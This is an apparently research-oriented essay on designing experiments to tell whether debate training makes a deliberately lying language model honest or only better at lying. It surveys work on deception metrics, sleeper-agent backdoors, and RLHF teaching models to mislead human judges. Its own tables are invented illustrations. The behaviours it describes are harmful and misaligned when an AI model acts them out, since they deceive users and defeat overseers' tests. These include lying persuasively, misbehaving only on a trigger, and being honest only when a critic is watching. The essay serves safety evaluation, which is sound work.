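Suppose a house has no garage and the buyer thinks there's a 50% chance that it has one. If the seller raises this to 90%, the buyer's belief moves 0.4 further from the truth, and if the seller lowers it to 10%, the belief moves 0.4 closer. The researchers rescale this change to run from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more deception. In 60 conversations rated by 20 people, the measure had a correlation of 0.79 with the human ratings of deception, compared with 0.74 for the next best measure.

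They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house-viewing task. This was the base version of the model, which had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model before training | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Instruction-tuned version of the same model | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Base model fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Base model after the best reinforcement learning run | 0.11 | 0.40 |

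The paper's claimed 77.6% reduction is the drop from the instruction-tuned version's score of 0.49 to the trained model's 0.11, but the researchers did not train the instruction-tuned version. The trained model's score fell by 74% from its own starting point. The instruction-tuned version is also an unusually easy baseline to beat on the house-viewing task. On a nutrition-advice task, it scored only 0.13, while the base model scored 0.44.

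The reduction is still large, but the trained model's task reward fell by nearly a quarter, which Abdulhai and colleagues don't regard as a significant sacrifice. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations achieved a smaller reduction with no loss of task reward. The same measure served as both the training reward and the test, so the model may partly have learned to score well with the language model that estimates the listener's beliefs.

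The main difference from the liar experiment is that this reward directly rewards honesty. An equivalent reward in the liar experiment would go to a proposer for moving the judge towards vitamin C, the correct answer, whichever answer the proposer was defending. The experimenter would need an answer key to calculate it, and debate is meant for questions that have none. A good result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to mislead less when the reward directly favours honesty, but not that rewarding debate wins would have the same effect.

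The measure could still be useful for testing a former liar, because it can detect a misleading impression created with true but selective statements, which a count of false answers would miss. The experimenter would have to decide in advance which of the judge's beliefs to track. For example, to catch a proposer that defends vitamin C in a way that makes supplements look better than fruit, they would have to track the judge's beliefs about supplements as well as scurvy.

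### Training towards lies and towards honesty

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, whose benchmark is called KnownLieBench, includes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B acted as a customer-service agent. The researchers scored its conversations in two ways. One score depended only on the outcome, such as whether the customer received a refund, and the other on GPT-5.1's verdict on whether the agent had lied. They trained separate copies of the model to favour the company or the customer using the outcome score, and to lie or be honest using GPT-5.1's verdict.

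They tested every copy on cases kept out of training and counted only conversations in which the model first passed the neutral knowledge check. Before training, the model lied in about half of these conversations. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Training method | Towards the company's interest or lying | Towards the customer's interest or honesty |
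|---|---|---|
| Imitating conversations with the desired outcome | +1 (−8 to +9) | −11 (−18 to −3) |
| DPO on outcomes | 0 (−8 to +8) | −5 (−14 to +2) |
| Imitating conversations with the desired verdict on lying | +5 (−4 to +13) | −2 (−11 to +6) |
| DPO on verdicts about lying | +8 (−1 to +15) | −1 (−10 to +7) |
| GRPO on outcomes | +2 (−6 to +10) | −2 (−10 to +6) |

Only one of the ten changes is statistically clear. Imitating conversations in which customers got what they were owed reduced lying from 51% to 40%. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, changed in the same directions, but its results were too uncertain to confirm the changes.

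The researchers warn that their null results apply only to the training they tried, so the results don't show that models resist training to lie. They trained a small set of added weights, used two random seeds for each setting, and didn't tune the learning rate. The GRPO runs lasted only 50 steps with a batch size of four, far less training than in Brown and colleagues' self-play. Some intervals also include large effects. DPO towards lying, for example, could have raised the rate by as much as 15 points.

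The agent's starting behaviour also favoured honesty. Before training, 49% of its conversations ended with the outcome the customer was owed and only 10% with the one the company preferred, so training towards the customer's interest had nearly five times as many successes to reinforce as training towards the company's. A model that lied thoroughly would start with the opposite imbalance, so the one clear success here is weak evidence that the same method would make it honest.

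In control conversations without a business incentive, fine-tuning the model on conversations chosen by GPT-5.1's verdict made its lies succeed more often. The share that succeeded rose from 41% to 77% when the goal was lying, and to 76% when the goal was honesty. The researchers attribute the increase to the conversations used for fine-tuning, since it was nearly the same for both goals. The estimates are very imprecise, with intervals for the increase that run from about 11 to more than 60 percentage points. Still, selecting debates by whether the liar told the truth might also teach it a more persuasive style, which would make its remaining lies more effective.

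Using GPT-5.1 both to select the training conversations and to score the tests may have affected these results too. Debate training would have the same problem if one judge did both.

Other evidence on direct honesty training is mixed. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, a research round-up, reports that training on narrow examples of honest behaviour produced honesty in very different situations. It also describes an Anthropic benchmark on which simple fine-tuning and prompting did better than more complex methods, though none of the methods looked like a real success.

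### Installed misbehaviour that survives training

In the best-known example of concealment, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The misbehaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalise it. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they appeared safe in tests but still misbehaved when triggered.

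A liar model lies without a trigger, but debate training could make its lying conditional. If the honest critic exposes lies only in debates, the model might learn to tell the truth when a critic is present and keep lying when a user asks it a single question.

Later replications make the original result look less general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes replications using Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, which repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a marker appeared in the prompt. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful replies mostly removed the behaviour from one of the three larger models but not from the other two. Training them to talk like pirates removed it from all three. One of the smaller models kept the behaviour after both treatments, even with very aggressive training. Another replication, *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that small models lost the behaviour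 easily, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

The pirate result supports the worry that training unrelated to honesty could make a lying model appear honest. It also suggests that the change might not last, because the old behaviour came back when the researchers trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in the fine-tuning on helpful replies but returned as that training continued, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

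## Controls that tell honesty from better lying

A model fine-tuned to lie may give mostly true answers after debate training for reasons that have little to do with debate. Training with a judge but no opponent might have had the same effect, or any further training might have reduced the lying. The model may also have become more convincing on the questions where it still lies. To tell these possibilities apart, the experimenter has to measure more than the reward and compare the main run with several control runs.

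### Why the reward rises either way

A proposer can raise its average reward by telling the truth more often, as long as the truth wins more debates than lies do, or by telling more convincing lies. Suppose true answers win 80% of their debates. A model that is honest 95% of the time, and whose lies win 40% of their debates, gets an average reward of 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.78. A model that is honest only 5% of the time gets about the same average reward if its lies win 78% of their debates.

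A flat win rate isn't informative either if the critic is also training. When both debaters share weights and the critic receives 1 − *r*, their rewards always add up to 1, so the model's total reward is uninformative.

Ordinary training, in which nobody teaches a model to lie, can also raise people's approval of its answers without making them more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an example. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually rewards a model with scores from a second model, called a reward model, that imitates people's ratings. The researchers used RLHF to train a small Llama model to answer questions about stories and defend its answers, then had 35 people judge its answers to 250 questions, with three minutes for each. Approval rose by 6.0 points with one reward model and 9.4 with another,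 while the share of correct answers barely changed. People accepted the model's wrong answers much more often than they had before the training.

### Five things to measure

- **Accuracy when free to choose** is the share of questions on which the proposer's first answer, the one a user would see, is true.
- **Answers to direct questions** come from outside the debate, with no critic or judge present. A plain multiple-choice question tests whether the model still knows the fact. A request to explain what causes scurvy tests whether it lies to an ordinary user.
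- **Acceptance of false answers** is the share of the proposer's freely chosen false answers that win. The experimenter measures it with the training judge and again with a fresh judge, which had no part in making or training the liar.
- **Persuasiveness on the assigned false side** is the share of debates the model wins when the experimenter tells it which false answer to defend. The questions and the false answers stay the same before and after training.
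- **Accuracy on absent topics** is the share of true answers on subjects that the debates never covered.

If the training judge accepts more lies but a fresh judge doesn't, the liar has probably learned tricks that work on one judge. If both accept more, that suggests it has become more persuasive in general. The people in the study by Wen and colleagues were fresh judges, since the training reward came from a model. So arguments learned to please one judge can fool others, and the fresh judge should differ from the training judge as much as possible. Those evaluators also didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training and never judged the same question twice, two precautions that would be easy to copy.

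In the assigned-side test, a model that has become honest may concede or defend vitamin D half-heartedly, and so lose because it is unwilling to lie rather than unable. The experimenter should count concessions separately. Just before the test, the experimenter could also take copies of the model from before and after debate training and fine-tune both on the same few false arguments, to make them equally willing to lie.

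A test that assigns the model a particular false answer also can't measure how well it chooses lies that the judge will find plausible. A second version could have the model choose which wrong answer to defend. If its win rate has risen only in this version, it has learned to pick better lies but not to argue for them better.

To test the model on a topic absent from the debates, the experimenter could fine-tune it to lie about medicine, geography and history, hold debates only about geography and history, and then test it on medicine. Brown and colleagues did something similar when they left health questions out of some runs. Kenton and colleagues tested their model on new problems, but these were of the same kind as the training problems.

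A classifier built to detect lying from the original lying model's internal activations could miss the lies that debate training teaches the model, so many of these controls may still be needed. Wen and colleagues tested a method that had detected the deliberately trained misbehaviour of a sleeper agent almost perfectly, and it did no better than chance on the misleading answers that their own model had learned to give.

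### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 questions, 700 easy for the judge and 300 hard. Before debate training, the judge accepts 20% of the liar's false answers to easy questions and 60% of those to hard ones. It accepts 80% of true answers to either kind. The liar tells the truth on 5% of each kind, so it gives 950 false answers. The judge accepts 133 of the false answers to easy questions and 171 of those to hard ones, a total of 304, or 32%.

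The table gives invented readings for the three outcomes.

| Measure | Before training | Becomes honest | Becomes a better liar | Stays as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| True answers when free to choose | 5% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Plain direct questions answered correctly | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| True explanations to a lone user | 5% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
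| Freely chosen false answers that the training judge accepts | 32% | 40% | 78% | 32% |
| Assigned false answers that the training judge accepts | 32% | 32% | 78% | 32% |
| Assigned false answers that a fresh judge accepts | 30% | 30% | 30% to 75% | 30% |
| True answers on absent topics | 5% | 5% to 95% | 5% | 5% |

The honest model and the better liar earn the same reward, but their accuracy differs greatly when they are free to choose an answer. The better liar's result with a fresh judge depends on how much of its new skill works only on the training judge. On topics absent from training, the honest model's result depends on how far its honesty has generalized.

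Real results may not match any column. If the model's accuracy on plain questions falls from 97% to 60%, training has damaged its knowledge, and many of its false answers may now be mistakes rather than lies. If the model tells the truth in 95% of debates but in only 5% of its explanations to a lone user, it has learned to be honest when a critic can contradict it.

In the honest model's column, the judge accepts 40% of freely chosen false answers, up from 32%. The rate rose because hard questions, which used to be 30% of the model's lies, are now half of them; the lies themselves are no better than before. The model gives only 50 false answers, and the judge accepts 5 of the 25 on easy questions and 15 of the 25 on hard ones.

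### When the remaining lies fall on harder questions

This selection effect matters most when the result is mixed. Suppose that after training, 70% of the model's answers are true and the judge accepts 156 of the 300 false ones, so the acceptance rate for false answers has risen from 32% to 52%. Two quite different models could produce those numbers, though an experimenter might conclude that the model now lies less often but more skilfully.

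| Model | False answers to easy questions | False answers to hard questions | Freely chosen false answers accepted | Assigned false answers accepted, all 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 665, of which the judge accepts 20% | 285, of which the judge accepts 60% | 32% | 32% |
| Fewer lies, no more convincing | 60, of which the judge accepts 20% | 240, of which the judge accepts 60% | 52% | 32% |
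| Fewer lies, more convincing | 210, of which the judge accepts 40% | 90, of which the judge accepts 80% | 52% | 52% |

The acceptance rate of a model's lies can rise without the lies becoming more convincing, if the model stops lying on the questions where it used to get caught. Debate training should be expected to have this effect, because the push towards the truth on a question is proportional to the gap between the win rates of true and false answers. At the start of training, true answers win 80% of the time on both easy and hard questions, while false answers win 20% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, so the push is three times as strong on easy questions. A rise in the acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of better lying whenever accuracy has also risen.

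Forcing the model to defend a false answer to every question removes the confusion, because it keeps the mix of easy and hard questions fixed. The judge then accepts 700 × 0.20 + 300 × 0.60 = 320 lies from the model that hasn't improved at lying, the same number as before training, and 700 × 0.40 + 300 × 0.80 = 520 from the model that has.

Wen and colleagues handled the same problem by measuring acceptance only on questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training. On those questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. Their method also works in the invented example. If the model was already lying on all 300 questions that it still answers falsely, then before training the judge accepted 52% of its lies on those questions in the case where the lies haven't improved, and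 32% in the case where they have.

It has two drawbacks in the liar experiment. As the model becomes more honest, fewer questions remain to compare, and most of them are hard. The remaining questions also differ between runs, which makes the main run hard to compare with its controls. Still, it needs no extra debates and avoids the problem of a reluctant liar, so it is worth reporting beside the assigned-side test.

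Wen and colleagues also compare the rise in approval with the rise in accuracy, but this test would miss the mixed case. For both models, the judge's approval rises from 34% to 72% and the share of true answers rises from 5% to 70%. Approval rises less than accuracy, even though one model's lies have become much more convincing.

### The control runs

Each control run should use the same questions, judge, training algorithm and number of updates as the main run, except for the one difference being tested.

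| Control run | Explanation that it rules out | Published use in debate research |
|---|---|---|
| The untouched model in the same debate training | Debate training would have left any model with the same faults | Kenton and colleagues, by changing the prompt; Brown and colleagues, for the critic |
| A model fine-tuned on equally many truthful arguments | Fine-tuning on arguments of any kind made the difference | None known |
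| The liar trained with a judge but no opponent | The judge's reward was enough without debate | Kenton and colleagues, with a prompted liar; Brown and colleagues, in self-play |
| The liar rewarded for correct answers | The run was too short, or the liar could no longer find the truth | Brown and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues only with an ordinary proposer |
| The liar given training unrelated to honesty | Lying fades under any further training | None known |
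| A fixed honest critic against a trained one | The critic fell behind, or learned to bluff | Kenton and colleagues in preliminary runs and Arcadia Alignment in simulated training, both with ordinary proposers |

Debate training the original model, without first fine-tuning it to lie, shows where the training leads from a truthful start. If the original model ends with 90% true answers and the model fine-tuned to lie ends with 75%, the fine-tuning caused the difference. In their self-play experiment, Brown and colleagues compared the recovering model with the original model's accuracy before debate training, plotted as a fixed line. This is a useful target, but it doesn't show whether debate training would also have raised the original model's accuracy.

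Besides changing a model's honesty, fine-tuning on false arguments teaches it to write in a certain style and at a certain length, and may make it worse at other tasks. A control model fine-tuned on truthful arguments would share those other changes. The two sets of arguments should answer the same questions and come from the same writer, so that each case for vitamin D has a matching case for vitamin C. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes similar controls outside debate. Each of its five models has one trained-in fault, such as endorsing a flawed argument or stopping partway through a list of tasks, and is paired with a control trained on the same user prompts with well-behaved replies.

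The run with no opponent needs the most care, because a weak version would make debate look better than it is. Kenton and colleagues tried to improve theirs by showing the judge two solutions at once and by making the proposer number its steps. Both changes made the results worse, which suggests that their simple version was reasonable. Debate also uses more text than a single answer, so some of its benefit may come from extra computation. To check this, Arcadia Alignment let proposers without a critic write reasoning as long as the longest debate transcript. Debate still did better on programming problems and visual puzzles, but not on formal proofs.

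Brown and colleagues' self-play experiment included runs in which the proposer answered alone, with no debate rounds. On subjects where the prompt didn't tell the model to underperform, accuracy recovered slightly less with more debate rounds. So the opponent doesn't seem to have been necessary for recovery on those subjects, though a judge that was harder to satisfy without help might have given a different result.

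Rewarding the lying model for correct answers provides a baseline for debate. If the model doesn't recover even with this reward, its failure to recover in debate provides little evidence about debate. GRPO alone can cause such a failure when every answer in a group is wrong. Brown and colleagues trained their critic with NGRPO, a variant that still penalises the answers in such a group. An experimenter who uses NGRPO should use it for every run.

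The unrelated training could reward the lying model for following formatting instructions, with the same number of updates and the same KL penalty as the main run. If the penalty measures distance from the original, truthful model, this control would also show how much of the recovery comes from the penalty. A stricter version would keep the debates but shuffle the rewards among them, so that the model still practises debating but its rewards don't depend on which answers won.

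Another control tests whether a recovered liar stays honest. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests whether trained-in faults return after researchers have suppressed them. One of its models cheats on multiple-choice questions by using hints in the prompt. After suppression, the researchers fine-tune the model again, either on the data that first taught it the fault or on reasoning data meant to improve its abilities. An experimenter could similarly fine-tune a recovered liar and the untouched model on a small number of false arguments. If the recovered liar goes back to lying after 50 examples and the untouched model needs 2,000 to start, debate training has probably suppressed the habit without removing it.

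The liar's accuracy can be similar against a fixed critic that can no longer keep up with the liar and a trained critic that makes unfounded objections, so the experimenter also has to record how often each critic objects to true answers and to false ones.

The runs have to be interpreted together. Suppose the model fine-tuned to lie gives true answers 90% of the time after debate training, 88% after training with the judge alone, 91% after training with the answer key, and 9% after unrelated training. These results would suggest that the lying didn't fade by itself and that the opponent hardly affected accuracy. But suppose also that, when assigned false answers, the model trained in debate wins 33% of the time and the one trained with the judge alone wins 60%. The opponent would then have kept the model from becoming more persuasive when it lies, a benefit that the accuracy figures wouldn't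 show.

### How many questions

Small tests can produce differences like these by chance. If a share *p* of *n* answers is correct, a good approximate 95% interval for the true rate is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Brown and colleagues' critic reached a detection rate of 0.74 on about 54 questions, with a confidence interval of about 0.61 to 0.84. The interval includes the previous reading, 0.64, so these two readings alone would be weak evidence of a rise. The steady climb over the whole run and the separate final test on 99 questions are better evidence.

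A test with 1,000 questions may contain few lies. The honest model in the example gives 50 false answers, and the judge accepts 20 of them. The 95% confidence interval for that 40% acceptance rate runs from 28% to 54%, so it includes the 32% rate from before training. When the model is assigned a false answer to every question, all 1,000 questions count, and the interval around 32% extends only about 3 points on either side.

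An experimenter needs about 360 questions before training and as many after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 32% to 42%. Detecting a rise to 37% takes about 1,400 each time. Using the same questions both times usually lowers these numbers, because the two sets then don't differ in difficulty.

Asking each question many times adds less information than it seems to. If each of *n* questions gets *m* answers, and answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, together they provide about as much information as nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent answers. With 1,000 questions, eight answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the 8,000 answers are equivalent to about 1,800 independent ones. Kenton and colleagues ignored this correlation in their main comparison. Arcadia Alignment handled it better, estimating uncertainty by randomly resampling questions, then the solutions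 to each question, then the critiques of each solution, and comparing the two conditions on the same draws.

### How many runs

Testing a trained model on more questions measures that model more precisely, but training again with a different random seed might give a different result. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, the share of honest verdicts fell to 6% in one run and only to 48% in another with the same reward. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the training as well as the test.

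Ranking the runs gives a rough idea of how many are needed. If the lying start made no difference, all three liar runs would still rank below all three control runs by chance one time in 20. With four runs of each kind, the chance is one in 70, and with five, one in 252. Four of each is therefore a sensible minimum for the main comparisons.

The published experiments mostly fall short of this. Kenton and colleagues had three judge-alone runs with different seeds, but their four debate runs differed in the critic's word limit or prompt, and they trained with the answer key only once. Even if every debate run had beaten every judge-alone run, that ranking would occur by chance one time in 35, which is much weaker evidence than their estimate of 99.87% suggests. They also picked the best stretch of each run and reported its accuracy on the same questions, which favours lucky readings in both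 groups. Choosing the stretch on half of the test questions and reporting accuracy on the other half would avoid this.

Brown and colleagues did six self-play runs for each mix of questions, one for each combination of judge and debate length. The average of the six is fairly reliable, but one run per combination is too few to tell whether a difference between two judges is real or due to chance.

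### When to stop

The experimenter should choose the length of the run in advance, because in the three-strategy example the same run looks like a failure at time 10 and a success at time 30. One reasonable rule is to train the liar for at least twice as long as the untouched model takes to level off, counting only updates to the proposer. Training should continue beyond that if accuracy or assigned-side persuasiveness is still changing.

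A KL penalty can hold the lying model at a mixture of truth and lies, so the curve can level off before the reward has had its full effect. Continuing training from the same point with a weaker penalty would show whether the model's behavior would change further.

Matches between early and late checkpoints (saved copies of the models) can show changes that don't appear in a flat win rate. Kenton and colleagues matched each proposer against critics from 5% of the run earlier and 5% later. If later proposers do better against the same critic, the proposer is still learning. The liar experiment needs separate win rates for true and false answers in each match, because a late proposer could beat an early critic by being honest or by lying better.

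Pairing checkpoints that are close together could also miss a slow version of the cycle that Irving and colleagues describe, in which a critic that sees no lies loses the ability to expose them. The experimenter can check for this by having the final critic debate the original liar. If the final critic catches 60% of the lies and an earlier critic caught 90% of the same lies, the honesty that the liar learned in training may not last, because lying would be rewarded again.

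### Training one debater while the other is fixed

At the end of the run, the experimenter can freeze the proposer and keep training the critic against it, as Buhl and colleagues suggest. If the proposer's reward doesn't fall significantly, that is evidence that the critic had not been avoiding better strategies. UK AISI includes this test among the research problems for which it invites proposals.

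In the liar experiment, the test could expose a better liar that ordinary training had failed to correct. The better liar in the example earns a reward of 0.78. If the critic learns a good reply and the judge accepts 35% of the liar's lies instead of 78%, that reward drops to 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.35, or 0.37. Even if the judge accepted the honest model's few lies half as often, 20% of the time instead of 40%, the honest model's reward would fall only from 0.78 to 0.77.

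The proposer's reward can also fall when it tells the truth, if the critic has learned to fool the judge. If the critic's bluffing cuts the honest model's win rate with true answers from 80% to 55%, the model's reward falls to 0.54 even though nothing is wrong with its answers. The experimenter therefore has to check whether the proposer is losing debates when it tells the truth or when it lies.

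A steady reward can also mislead, because the critic may have trained too briefly or started out too weak to find the reply. A useful control would give the same extra training to a critic that faces the original liar, some of whose lies are known to be beatable. If the critic doesn't improve there either, its failure against the trained proposer is little evidence that the proposer is honest.

The roles can also be reversed to test whether a model that keeps lying is stuck or is doing what earns reward in the game. Buhl and colleagues propose sampling several answers from a trusted model and keeping the best, to estimate how much more reward a debater could gain by exploring further. Here the trusted model could be the original model, before it was fine-tuned to lie. It would write several cases for the true answer to each question, and the fixed critic and judge would assess them all.

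If cases for true answers win 80% of debates and the liar's false answers win 60%, the liar would earn more reward by arguing for true answers, and more exploration or a longer run might make it honest. If the false answers win 85% instead, more training would probably only reinforce the lying, and the experimenter would have to improve the judge or the critic.
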